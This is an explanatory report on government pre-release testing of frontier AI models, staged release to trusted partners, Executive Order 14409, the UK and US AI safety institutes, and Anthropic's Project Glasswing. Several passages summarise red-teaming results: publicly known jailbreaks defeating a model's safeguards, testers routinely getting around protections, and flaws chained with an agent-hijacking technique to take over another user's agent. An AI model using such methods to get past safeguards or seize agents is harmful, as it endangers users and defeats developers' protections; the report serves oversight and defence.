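# Government Access to Frontier AI Models Before Release, and the Order in Which Others Receive Them

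## How a frontier model is released in stages

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable of its time. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are among the few companies that develop the best-known ones. The public rarely receives such a model as soon as its training ends. The developer's staff use it first, government specialists may test it, and selected organisations may work with it before ordinary customers can. Since June 2026, US Executive Order 14409 has invited developers to give the federal government access to their most cyber-capable models for up to 30 days before "other trusted partners" receive them.

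Release was a matter of degree long before that order. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) sets out six levels of access: fully closed, gradual or staged, hosted, through a cloud service or programming interface, downloadable, and fully open. More open release spreads power more widely and makes misuse harder to control. A staged release also gives different groups the model at different times. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) gives an example in which outside auditors and expert "red-teamers" (people who attack a system to find its weak points) get the model before the general public, and the developer can add protections before the next group receives it.

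Developers give very different kinds of access at different stages. A model consists of parameters, or weights, which are numbers set during training and stored in a very large file. Anyone with the file and enough computing power can run the model. Most customers never get the file; they send requests to computers that the developer controls and receive answers. Researchers call this structured access. According to the summary in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), it lets the developer enforce its rules of use, monitor customers and revoke their access.

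Safeguards are the training, filters and account checks that stop a model from helping with harmful requests. Training makes the model inclined to refuse. Filters inspect requests and answers as they pass through the developer's computers, and account checks establish who is asking. Because filters and account checks are separate from the weights, a developer can set them differently for different customers of the same model. This also means that anyone who obtains the weights can run the model without the developer's filters and checks.

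### From internal use to open weights

Every frontier model starts as an internal one. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines internal deployment as making a system available only to the organisation that developed it. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) counts a model as internally deployed if it does privileged tasks such as AI research, generating training data or maintaining core infrastructure, even if outsiders can use it too. Under this second definition, internal deployment comes first and continues through all the later stages.

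Inside the company, a model may run with different safeguards and wider permissions than customers will get. Stix and colleagues think it plausible that companies use such systems with incomplete guardrails, though they say there is no public evidence either way. The company can end an employee's access at any time but cannot recall a stolen copy of the weights, and Charnock and colleagues list theft among the risks for internal models. Outsiders see little of this stage because legal duties apply mainly when a developer releases a system externally, according to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026). *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that researchers also know far less about how companies decide on internal use than about how they decide on public release.

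If the developer agrees, government testers may receive the model next for pre-deployment evaluation, which tests its capabilities and safeguards before release. In the United States, developers' main point of contact for this work is a centre at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. The centre began as the US AI Safety Institute, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it in June 2025 as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. Since autumn 2026 it has been called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its mandate includes voluntary agreements with developers and unclassified evaluations of risks such as cyber attacks and biological and chemical weapons, according to NIST's *Center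 for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. Its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), also tests frontier models.

These testers often work with fewer safeguards than any customer will. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, developers frequently supply versions with the safeguards reduced or removed so that evaluators can examine dangerous capabilities thoroughly. If a model refuses to write an attack, evaluators learn very little about how good the attack would have been. Testers also probe the safeguards themselves. Charnock and colleagues recount how British and American government teams found ways past unreleased versions of developers' filters, and how the developers used the findings to strengthen their protections.

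The government window is the limited period in which government specialists have a model before the next group receives it. Where the arrangement is voluntary, a developer could in principle end the window early, but the specialists would keep what they had already learned.

A trusted partner is an organisation that the developer, perhaps together with the government, chooses to receive a model before the public does. The executive order uses the term "trusted partner" without defining it, as the law firm Latham & Watkins points out in *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework*. The usual purpose of early access is to find and fix vulnerabilities (software flaws that an intruder could use). The partner stage is the period in which trusted partners have the model and the public does not. Early access also has commercial value. Membership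 of the partner programme may be "one of the hottest tickets in corporate America", according to The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist*.

A developer may also give approved partner organisations a version of the model with some safeguards lifted, while offering another version of the same underlying model for general use. The Reuters text in TechCentral's *US government puts GPT-5.6 behind closed doors* describes this arrangement. As long as the model runs on the developer's computers, the developer can monitor how partners use it and cut off their access.

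Some developers then add a limited or paid preview. Preview customers do not need a defensive role; they may simply have applied early or be willing to pay. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) describes beta tests and gated access for models whose weights will eventually be open. The developer admits relatively few people, looks for unexpected uses and adjusts the safeguards before admitting more. It can withdraw access as easily as it could from partners, provided that it has not shared the weights.

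General availability is when any ordinary customer can use the model. It typically follows the partner stage, according to the law firm Fenwick in *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*. The public version normally has the full set of safeguards. A public launch draws the most attention of any stage, but the developer can still largely reverse it by closing accounts, tightening filters or taking the model off the market.

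An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which the research group Concordia AI wrote with the Chinese developer Z.AI, calls such releases one-directional because a developer can open a closed model later but cannot close an open one. After release, the developer can no longer control access, monitor use or withdraw the model. Users can remove safeguards by fine-tuning, which means training the model a little further on their own examples, and can share the altered copy with any number of people. Corrections reach only those who choose to install them. Running and altering the largest models still takes a great deal of computing power and skill, so Tse and colleagues expect the risk of deliberate misuse to lie mainly with well-resourced actors. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy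 for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) concludes that checks before an open release matter more than checks before any other kind.

A capability can also reach unrestricted use without any decision by its first developer. A rival may build an equally capable model and sell it, or publish its weights, on quite different terms. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), a report on AI and cyber defence, warns that access restrictions cannot fully stop adversaries, who may turn to open models just behind the frontier, steal an advanced model or develop their own. Capability diffusion is the spread of an ability from a model's first holder to everyone else, through access, imitation or theft. A developer controls access by ordering the stages of release, but it has much less control over imitation, and its protection against theft depends on how well it guards the weights.

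### Why the order matters in cyber security

A model that can find unnoticed flaws in the code of a widely used program can help the program's maintainers write and distribute a correction, known as a patch, but it can also show an intruder where to break in. Because both uses rely on the same skill, a developer cannot easily remove the harmful one and keep the helpful one, but it can decide who gets the model first.

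*Asymmetry by Design* calls this "differential access", which means shaping access to AI systems with advanced cyber capabilities so that defenders gain the advantage. The report proposes stricter access as capabilities grow. Developers would promote wide adoption of lower-risk models, but for riskier ones they would manage access and check who the customers are. They would deny access to the most dangerous models by default, admitting only a few defenders or, in the extreme case, only themselves and governments. In the report's scenario, a developer gives vetted security researchers and open-source programmers early use of an AI agent that finds vulnerabilities, then releases it more broadly later.

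Withholding the model from everyone would not achieve the same thing, because adversaries might acquire a similar tool in another way while the people responsible for hospitals, banks and telephone networks had nothing to match it. *Asymmetry by Design* calls the resulting exposure an "offensive overhang".

Staging aims to give defenders a head start, meaning the days between when they receive a capability and when attackers obtain its equal. The value of this head start depends on what defenders do with it. Flaws must still be repaired once they are found, and many organisations lack the staff and expertise to use such a model at all. A partner's early access does not make a small hospital safer until the hospital's software supplier has issued a patch and someone at the hospital has installed it. This is one reason the same report suggests that, when access must be narrow, developers favour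 defenders whose work protects others, such as software suppliers and security firms.

There is a serious case against narrow access. *Asymmetry by Design* concedes that strict limits hold back the defensive benefits of wider adoption. Tse and colleagues count cyber defence among the advantages of open weights, because defenders can inspect and adapt the model and run it on their own machines without depending on a few closed providers. The disagreement is partly about whether a few selected defenders with a head start will fix more flaws than many defenders without one. The answer may depend on the kind of software and how soon attackers would have caught up anyway.

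The argument for giving defenders a head start is specific to cyber security, where they can use the model to fix the weaknesses it exposes. If a model could help someone make a biological weapon, early access might help governments prepare, but no software patch would remove the threat.

### Three purposes of early government access

A government may want early access to a model to measure how dangerous the model is, to defend its own systems with it, or to have a say in who receives it next. Public discussion often treats these purposes as one, although they require different people and different lengths of access. All three appear in Executive Order 14409, which the Federal Register published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).

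To measure a model's capabilities, a small group of specialists runs a set of tests, preferably on a version with reduced safeguards, and reaches a judgement. The order directs agencies to build a classified process for assessing cyber capabilities, and a model that passes a classified threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The Director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals-intelligence agency, makes that determination after consulting other officials. Once the tests are over, the government no longer needs the model for this purpose.

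Administrators who use a model for defence are more like customers than examiners. They run it against their own code and networks and then have to repair what it finds, so they may need it for much longer than examiners do, and they will want it again after each change to their systems. The order covers this use in a separate section on upgrading government systems, which also provides for helping state and local authorities and operators of critical infrastructure, such as rural hospitals and community banks, to obtain covered frontier models where appropriate.

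Officials can choose the next recipients with little or no access to the model. They need to know which organisations run essential services, which write software that many others rely on, and which can keep a powerful tool secure. The order provides for developers to work with the government to select trusted partners. According to Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework For AI Oversight And Cybersecurity*, the government therefore has a role in deciding both whether a model warrants special treatment and who gets early access.

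The same officials may serve more than one of these purposes. The White House Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD) is consulted on the design of the order's access framework. *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (Reuters, October 2026) relayed a report by The Information that Lutnick had also invited the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, to help manage CAISSI. The claim came from a senior Commerce Department official whom Reuters did not name. If it is right, an office consulted on the access rules would also help run the centre that tests the models.

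### Testing, notification and approval

Testing produces information about a model. Notification means that a developer tells an authority something, such as that a model exists or how the developer's staff are using it, and the authority need not examine the model. Approval means that the developer may not release the model until the authority consents. Without an approval requirement, a developer may still release a model after a worrying test or an alarming report, unless some other rule stops it.

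Charnock and colleagues describe two examples of notification in existing law, neither of which requires developers to get permission to release a model. California's SB 53 requires developers to assess catastrophic risk from the internal use of their models and to submit quarterly summaries of those assessments. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for model reports that include how the developer has used a model and expects it to be used.

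Executive Order 14409 provides for voluntary testing, and its section on frontier models rules out any reading that would authorise "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Critics doubt that testing will stay voluntary in practice. The Mondaq analysis suggests that participation may become close to mandatory, because a developer that stays out risks its reputation and invites national-security scrutiny, though the developer would still decide whether to release its model. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Conner, 2026) goes further by calling the system "licensing", which implies that developers in effect wait for the government's consent. The administration had not published the framework when Conner wrote in October 2026, so outsiders could not check either description against it.

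## Voluntary government testing before release, 2023 to May 2026

Government testing of unreleased models began in Britain three years before Executive Order 14409, and the terms were much vaguer than a 30-day window. In May 2023 Prime Minister Rishi Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in Downing Street. Each agreed to let a new British task force test their company's latest models before release, according to TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025). In June Sunak announced that the companies would give "early or priority access to models for research and safety purposes".

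Officials then had to work out what the companies had promised. TIME reports that the officials asked for the models' weights and that the companies refused, partly because other governments would then want the same. The officials dropped the request after finding that they could run their tests through a chat interface. They still worried that a company able to watch the tests on its own computers might adjust a model to pass them. Under a compromise, the companies kept no logs of the tests and did not ask individual testers to identify themselves, and the testers did not enter classified information into the models. For example, to learn whether a model could help with a dangerous virus, testers might ask for equally advanced help with a harmless one.

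### The Bletchley commitments and later complaints

Sunak hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. On its second day, ten countries, the European Union and most of the leading Western developers backed a statement published in the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023). They recognised the importance of working together to test the next generation of models for national-security, safety and societal risks, both before and after deployment. Governments also planned to build up their own testing capacity and to share results with other countries when it was safe to do so. The statement sets no length of time for testing, does not describe the access testers would get, and includes no consequence for a developer that launched a model untested.

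Sunak described the outcome more boldly in the UK government's *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing*, calling it a "historic agreement" under which governments and companies would test models before and after release. UKTN (2023), a British technology news site, quoted his claim that the companies had granted Britain "privileged access", but could not establish whether the deal was voluntary or binding. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* mentions a separate voluntary commitment that the government secured before the summit from Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic to give pre-release access to their latest models. Whether a developer later broke its word therefore depends partly on which promise it is judged against, and the summit statement is the weakest of them.

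The task force became the AI Safety Institute, which was renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025. UK AISI's *Fourth progress report* describes a first set of published results from April 2024, which came from models already available to the public. According to TIME, the institute had tested 16 models by January 2025, including at least three frontier models before launch: Google's Gemini Ultra, Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. Three unnamed people told TIME about the Gemini Ultra test, and two of them said it found no significant new risks.

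In early 2024 Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Meta pressed the institute to explain how long its tests would take and what would happen if it found a risk, according to *AI developers want the UK to move faster in testing AI models*, a short item relaying a Financial Times report. The Bletchley statement had not covered either point, and companies need to know both to plan a launch.

Critics outside the companies thought the access was too shallow. When Anthropic released the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, it said that the British institute had tested a near-final version. *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, guessed from Anthropic's silence on the details that the testers had received only minimal access. It argued that testers with so little access might miss dangerous abilities that users with much more time would eventually find. Google DeepMind, by contrast,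 had let some outside testers turn its safety protections down or off, and testing with reduced safeguards later became common in the United States.

A sharper dispute followed Google's release of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025. Google published a six-page model card, the document that explains how a developer built and tested a model, three weeks after the preview version became publicly available. Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*, reports that 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter objecting to the delay and to Google's refusal to confirm whether UK AISI had taken part in the testing. Google DeepMind replied that its models undergo checks "including by U.K. AISI" and that Gemini 2.5 was no exception. The reply, as Nolan quotes it, gives no date for the British tests, so they may have come after the release. The lawmakers wanted Google to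 count a model as deployed once the public could use it, and to publish exact testing timelines and the names of the testers. Outsiders could then have checked whether the British government received the model before the public did, and how long before.

### The American agreements of 2024

The US AI Safety Institute grew out of President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. On August 29, 2024, it announced separate memoranda of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic. The memoranda set up a framework for the institute to receive "major new models" before and after their public release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The institute also planned to work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to the companies. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) describes the memoranda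 as not legally binding.

NIST did not define a "major" model or give a minimum period of access when it announced the agreements. The arrangement was nevertheless more formal than the British one, because a named agency now had a written agreement with each company. TIME reports that in October 2024 the Biden administration issued a national-security memorandum that assigned the institute to test new frontier models and work with the NSA on classified evaluations.

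### Two joint tests in late 2024

The American and British institutes soon jointly tested two models, Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released on October 22, and OpenAI's o1, released on December 5. The institutes ran separate tests on each model and shared their findings with the developer before launch. They used multiple-choice questions, tasks that the model carried out step by step with software tools, and close observation by scientific experts. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* and *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* summarise the results. Some of these appear below, beside the best score among the older models that the institutes used for comparison.

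| Test | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Best older model | o1 | Best older model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US: 40 public cyber challenges solved | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| UK: "apprentice"-level cyber tasks solved | 36% | 29% | 36% | 46% |
| US: average improvement of a machine-learning model | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
| UK: software engineering tasks solved | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| UK: general reasoning tasks solved | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

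Much stronger models have since replaced both systems, but the scores still show what a short evaluation could establish. In cyber security, o1 solved three cryptography challenges that none of the older models had solved, and otherwise performed about as well as they did. Neither report gave a government much reason to fear the launch.

The results also depended heavily on how the evaluators set up the tests. The upgraded Claude averaged a 57% improvement in the machine-learning test before its October release. It was also among the older models compared with o1 in a later test, but the best of those models scored only 49% on what appears to be the same collection of tasks. The evaluators may have changed the tasks or the software around the model. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) explain in their technical report on Claude that they had tuned that software particularly for Claude, and that this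 could create arbitrary differences between models. In their technical report on o1, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) give its score on apprentice-level cyber tasks as 46%, equal to the best older model, but NIST's summary of the same test gives 36%.

The clearest warning was about safeguards. The American testers tried publicly known jailbreaks, which are inputs designed to make a model answer requests it should refuse, and most of them worked on the upgraded Claude. The British testers added their own methods and could "routinely" get around the protections. Earlier research had found similar weaknesses in other AI systems. NIST's summary mentions no change that Anthropic made in response before the launch.

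The institutes received a version of o1 that lacked the full set of safeguards planned for the public release. It also had trouble using software tools and formatting its answers. The evaluators worked around these problems but warned that a version better at using tools might score higher. Specialists from the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks, assisted the American team, as did health and homeland-security experts for the biology tests. Signals-intelligence staff were therefore helping a civilian institute evaluate an unreleased model well before the 2026 order.

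Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card October Addendum* covers the joint test in only one sentence. OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024) mentions that both institutes tested a version of the model but leaves out their results. The institutes published their findings four weeks after Claude's release and 13 days after o1's. The developers could act on the findings before launch, but customers learned of them only after the models were available.

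Neither institute published when it received either model, and NIST describes both periods of access only as "limited". If the American institute received access to Claude only after Anthropic signed its memorandum, it had the model for at most 54 days before release, and perhaps far fewer.

### Repeated work on safeguards in 2025

The work with OpenAI and Anthropic continued after the American institute became CAISI in June 2025. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the company's agreements as voluntary. The accounts published that year focus more on attempts to break and repair particular safeguards than on test scores.

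For example, government researchers found vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI system that can operate a computer on a user's behalf. OpenAI's engineers at first considered the vulnerabilities useless to an attacker because other protections would block an attack. The researchers then combined them with a known technique for hijacking AI agents and took over another user's agent about half the time, according to the cyber-security news site CyberScoop.

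The British institute worked with OpenAI from May to August 2025 on the safeguards of ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, concentrating on biological misuse. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI gave the testers non-public prototypes of its safeguard systems, as well as test models without guardrails. Testers can use the prototypes to look for weak points directly instead of guessing from the model's answers. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August, so this work was not a single period of access before one release.

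Anthropic followed a similar pattern with its Constitutional Classifiers, filters that watch for jailbreaks. It writes in *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* that both institutes tested several versions on models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before deployment, and that the findings helped it strengthen the filters. This is a better result than the 2024 reports could show, because the testers attacked a protection, the company revised it and the testers tried again. However, the evidence comes from Anthropic, which has an interest in presenting the collaboration as productive.

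### The agreements of May 2026

On May 5, 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. Five leading American developers therefore had agreements with CAISI before the executive order.

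The emphasis had moved towards national security. In 2024 NIST had spoken of research on safety risks and ways to reduce them. By 2026 it also wanted the agreements to help the government understand "the state of international AI competition". The agreements allow testing in classified settings, whereas British testers in 2023 had accepted limits that included keeping secret information out of their questions. Evaluators from across the government can take part and give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a CAISI-convened group of national-security specialists from several agencies.

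CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, including some of advanced models that their developers had not released. The total is hard to interpret because the agreements also cover assessments after release, and NIST did not break the number down, name the models or say how long any evaluation took. It does show that government testing had become a routine part of preparing for a launch, less than two years after the institute published its two joint reports of 2024.

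NIST's announcement gives no minimum or maximum length of access and does not say how close to its final form a model must be when testers receive it. It mentions no duty for CAISI to publish its findings, no duty for developers to fix the problems CAISI finds, and no power to delay a release. The agreements may contain terms that NIST did not announce, but NIST described the product improvements they support as voluntary. It also said the parties had drafted the agreements to be flexible enough to respond quickly to advances in AI. A fixed number of days would have reduced that flexibility, but developers would have known how long to wait and evaluators how long they had.

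Testers cannot delay a release, and this affects how they behave. UK AISI's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, told TIME that the institute wanted to preserve its relationships with the developers, and that this was hard to avoid in "a purely voluntary regime". A tester who publishes an embarrassing result or asks for more time may find it harder to get the next model. The developer can also leave a tester out, as Anthropic reportedly did to UK AISI with Mythos 5.1 in September 2026 (The Next Web, *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*).

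### How much evaluators can test in days

Running the tests may be the quickest part of an evaluation. In the American cyber test of o1, each model had ten attempts at each of 40 challenges from hacking competitions, or 400 attempts in all. An attempt ended after 100 messages if the model had not succeeded, and the test software stopped any shell command (a typed instruction to the computer) after three minutes, so commands could take up at most five hours of an attempt. Evaluators can run many attempts at once, so with enough computing power and fast enough access to the developer's servers, they could probably finish the whole set in a day or two.

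Preparing the tests and interpreting the results takes longer. In both 2024 exercises, staff first tried the model on practice tasks and read the results to see whether it had failed because it lacked the ability or because the setup was faulty. They adjusted the instructions and tools before running the full set of tests. With o1, some faults remained after the full set, so staff returned to the practice tasks and then ran the full set again. Specialists from the NSA and CISA also read records of the model's attempts and judged how realistic the challenges were. A faulty early version can use up much of a short testing period before the evaluators have a result they trust.

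Earlier access would give government evaluators more time, but with a less finished model. US AISI and UK AISI cautioned that an updated version of o1 might produce different findings. If a developer changes the model during testing, the evaluators must decide whether to repeat their work or report on a version that no customer will use.

A short test is much better at revealing a danger than at ruling one out. One successful attack shows that a model can carry it out, and known jailbreaks were enough to defeat Claude's safeguards. When a model fails at a task, the evaluators may not have found the right approach. US AISI and UK AISI expected users to discover techniques they had missed, and wrote that more time and resources could support firmer conclusions. They also declined to treat their results as evidence that a model was safe or fit for release. Irving told TIME that the science was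 not strong enough to "confidently rule out all risks" and that gaining more confidence would take far more resources.

Time alone would not have solved that problem. Irving thought some of the necessary experiments could be done only inside the companies, at least with the access his institute then had. Evaluators may therefore learn less about some risks from a month with a chat interface than from a week with the weights, provided they have the skills to study the weights.

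A prepared institute can report quickly. In the most recent dated example, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with strong cyber capabilities, in April 2026 and kept it from the public. UK AISI was the only government body outside the United States with access for safety testing, and it released its findings six days after the announcement, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). The testing may have begun before the announcement, so it may have taken longer than six days.

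On this evidence, a few days are enough to run existing tests on a model that works properly with the evaluators' software, and to notice a large jump in cyber ability. Evaluators who have weeks can also adapt their tools, bring in outside specialists and check surprising results. Repairing safeguards can take longer, because evaluators need to attack each new version again. The British work with OpenAI in 2025 lasted about three months or more. A 30-day window could be long enough to seriously measure what a model can do, but when it closed the developer might still be fixing the problems evaluators had found.

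## Giving selected defenders a model first, 2019 to May 2026

While governments arranged to test unreleased models, developers decided for themselves which outsiders would get a model first. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, which wrote unusually fluent text for its time. The full version had 1.5 billion parameters, but OpenAI published only a small one with 124 million because it feared that people would use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others online and produce spam. It released versions with 355 million parameters in May and 774 million in August, and let a few research groups study larger versions before the public could. It published the full model in November, having seen no strong evidence of misuse.

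Anyone could download each version of GPT-2 once it was released, so OpenAI could delay a release but not reverse it. For GPT-3 in 2020, OpenAI switched to structured access, which let approved customers use the model without downloading it. This was an early commercial use of the method.

The GPT-2 delay gave researchers time to study the model, but they had nothing to repair. Anthropic had a clearer use for the time when it withheld Claude Mythos Preview seven years later. In *Claude Mythos*, the blogger Zvi considers the worry about GPT-2 reasonable at the time, although the model proved harmless. He finds the case for withholding Mythos much more concrete, because attackers could have used it against nearly all the world's software.

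### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Mythos Preview widely on February 24, 2026. According to the model's system card, Anthropic first spent 24 hours checking whether the model might damage internal systems, a precaution it had never taken before.

The model turned out to be exceptionally good at finding and exploiting zero-day vulnerabilities, flaws that a program's developers do not yet know about. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compares it with Anthropic's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, on flaws in the Firefox browser. Opus 4.6 turned the flaws into working attacks only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181 working attacks when the researchers reran the experiment. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked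 Mythos Preview to find ways into software overnight and had a complete attack by morning. Anthropic had not trained the model specifically for this work, and the researchers attribute the ability to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy.

Anthropic decided to give the model to a small number of partners for defensive use only. In the system card, the company stated that its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, did not require this decision, and it judged catastrophic risks from the model to be low overall. Anthropic therefore made the most influential partner-first release at its own discretion.

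Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), launched on April 7, names eleven outside partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access. Many partners had been using the model for several weeks before the public announcement.

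Anthropic selected partners itself, looking for organisations whose systems made up a large part of what attackers could target. Open-source maintainers could apply through a separate programme. Partners were to look for weaknesses in their own systems and in open-source code, including by simulating attacks, and to share what they learned with one another as far as they could. Anthropic promised a public report within 90 days.

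Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits. After that, participants would pay $25 per million tokens (short fragments of text) sent to the model and $125 per million it produced. The company also gave $4 million to open-source security organisations.

Governments knew about the model before the public did. At the launch, Anthropic described "ongoing discussions with US government officials" about what the model could do in attack and defence, but gave no date for the first briefing. Government organisations, including UK AISI, were among the outside testers whose results fed into the company's risk assessment. Anthropic has not published a timetable showing whether any of them received the model before the first partners.

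On June 2 Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says the company worked on the expansion with existing partners, open-source maintainers and the US government. The new members included more suppliers of power, water, health care and communications, and each had to meet security requirements before receiving access. Anthropic chose organisations based on how much damage an attack on their code could do, and estimated that a major attack on most partners could affect more than 100 million people. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and the European Union's cyber-security agency, ENISA, also received access.

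### Finding flaws faster than people could fix them

Partners found flaws quickly. According to the May 22 update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity. Cloudflare, which runs much of the infrastructure that handles internet traffic, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them of high or critical severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Opus 4.6. Anthropic did not publish what share of their 10,000 findings the partners had fixed.

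Much more is known about the open-source software that Anthropic scanned itself. The model produces a list of possible flaws. Outside security firms then reproduce many of them and judge how serious they are, and Anthropic or the firms privately report the confirmed ones to the volunteers or organisations that maintain the software. Some maintainers ask to receive unchecked findings directly. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) reproduces the company's public count as of May and notes that "disclosed" means reported to maintainers, not made public. Anthropic (2026) gives the count for November 2.

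| Date in 2026 | Possible flaws found | Reported to maintainers | Patched | Patched, as share of reported | Patched, as share of found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 7 | Thousands | Not published | Not published | Not published | Under 1% |
| May 22 | 23,019 | 1,596 | 97 | 6.1% | 0.4% |
| Late August | 26,153 | No comparable total | 421 | Unknown | 1.6% |
| November 2 | 37,966 | 5,087 | 629 | 12.4% | 1.7% |

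The share of reported flaws that maintainers had patched doubled between May and November, but as far as Anthropic knew, seven in eight were still unpatched. The two dates are not strictly comparable, because the November count covers all of Anthropic's Claude models. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) also says the company had just removed many duplicates from the reported total, which by itself would raise the patched share. The last column uses a much larger base that includes false alarms and unchecked flaws, so it understates how well maintainers dealt with the reports they received.

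By May 22, maintainers had patched 75 (14%) of the 530 reported flaws that Anthropic counted as high or critical severity. Anthropic gave several reasons for the low number. Its policy normally allows 90 days before it publishes a flaw, and only 45 had passed since the launch. Some maintainers repair flaws without announcing it, so the company probably missed some patches. It also acknowledged that the reports were adding to an overloaded system, and some maintainers had asked it to slow down.

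Companies repaired their own code faster than open-source projects did. Claude Security, an Anthropic tool, scans code and suggests repairs. In three weeks, its customers used Claude Opus 4.7, a model already on general sale, to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities. Anthropic attributed the difference mainly to companies being able to change their own code at once, whereas open-source repairs usually had to go through volunteers. Open-source software would therefore have benefited more from extra people to check reports and write patches than from a longer head start with a better model.

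Outside specialists have questioned the figures. Garrity (2026), writing for VulnCheck, a company that sells information about vulnerabilities, checked the late-August count in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*. The dashboard showed 421 patched flaws, but Anthropic's itemised ledger listed only 202 as fixed. Among flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, and the maintainers 51.3%. Maintainers had already repaired 18 of the published flaws before Anthropic reported them. In April, by contrast, Carlini and colleagues had found that expert contractors agreed exactly with Claude's severity rating in 89% of 198 reports. Maintainers know best how people use their software, which may explain part of the gap.

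Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, complained that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic was asking the public to trust it without releasing details. Anthropic answers that publishing an unpatched flaw would help attackers. It instead publishes a cryptographic hash of each finding, a digital fingerprint that reveals nothing about the flaw but lets anyone check later that the company has not altered its description. The hash can show that Anthropic recorded a flaw at an early date, but in the meantime outsiders cannot use it to confirm that the flaw is real or serious.

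An unpatched flaw becomes more dangerous once an attacker discovers it. On June 2 Anthropic said it expected many other AI companies to have models of similar strength within six to 12 months. Anthropic's figures also do not measure how many organisations have installed the available patches.

### OpenAI's checks on applicants

In February 2026 OpenAI introduced Trusted Access for Cyber, which let individuals verify their identity automatically and gave a limited set of organisations more permissive models. According to Willison (2026), individuals submitted a photograph of a government identity document, which the verification company Persona processed. Businesses could request access for a team through their OpenAI representative.

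On April 14, a week after the Glasswing launch, OpenAI added more tiers to the programme and planned to extend it to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Users who gave more proof of their defensive work could get more capable tools. According to SecurityBrief, OpenAI wanted access to depend on who the user was, how they used the model and other signs of trustworthiness, as well as on restrictions built into the model.

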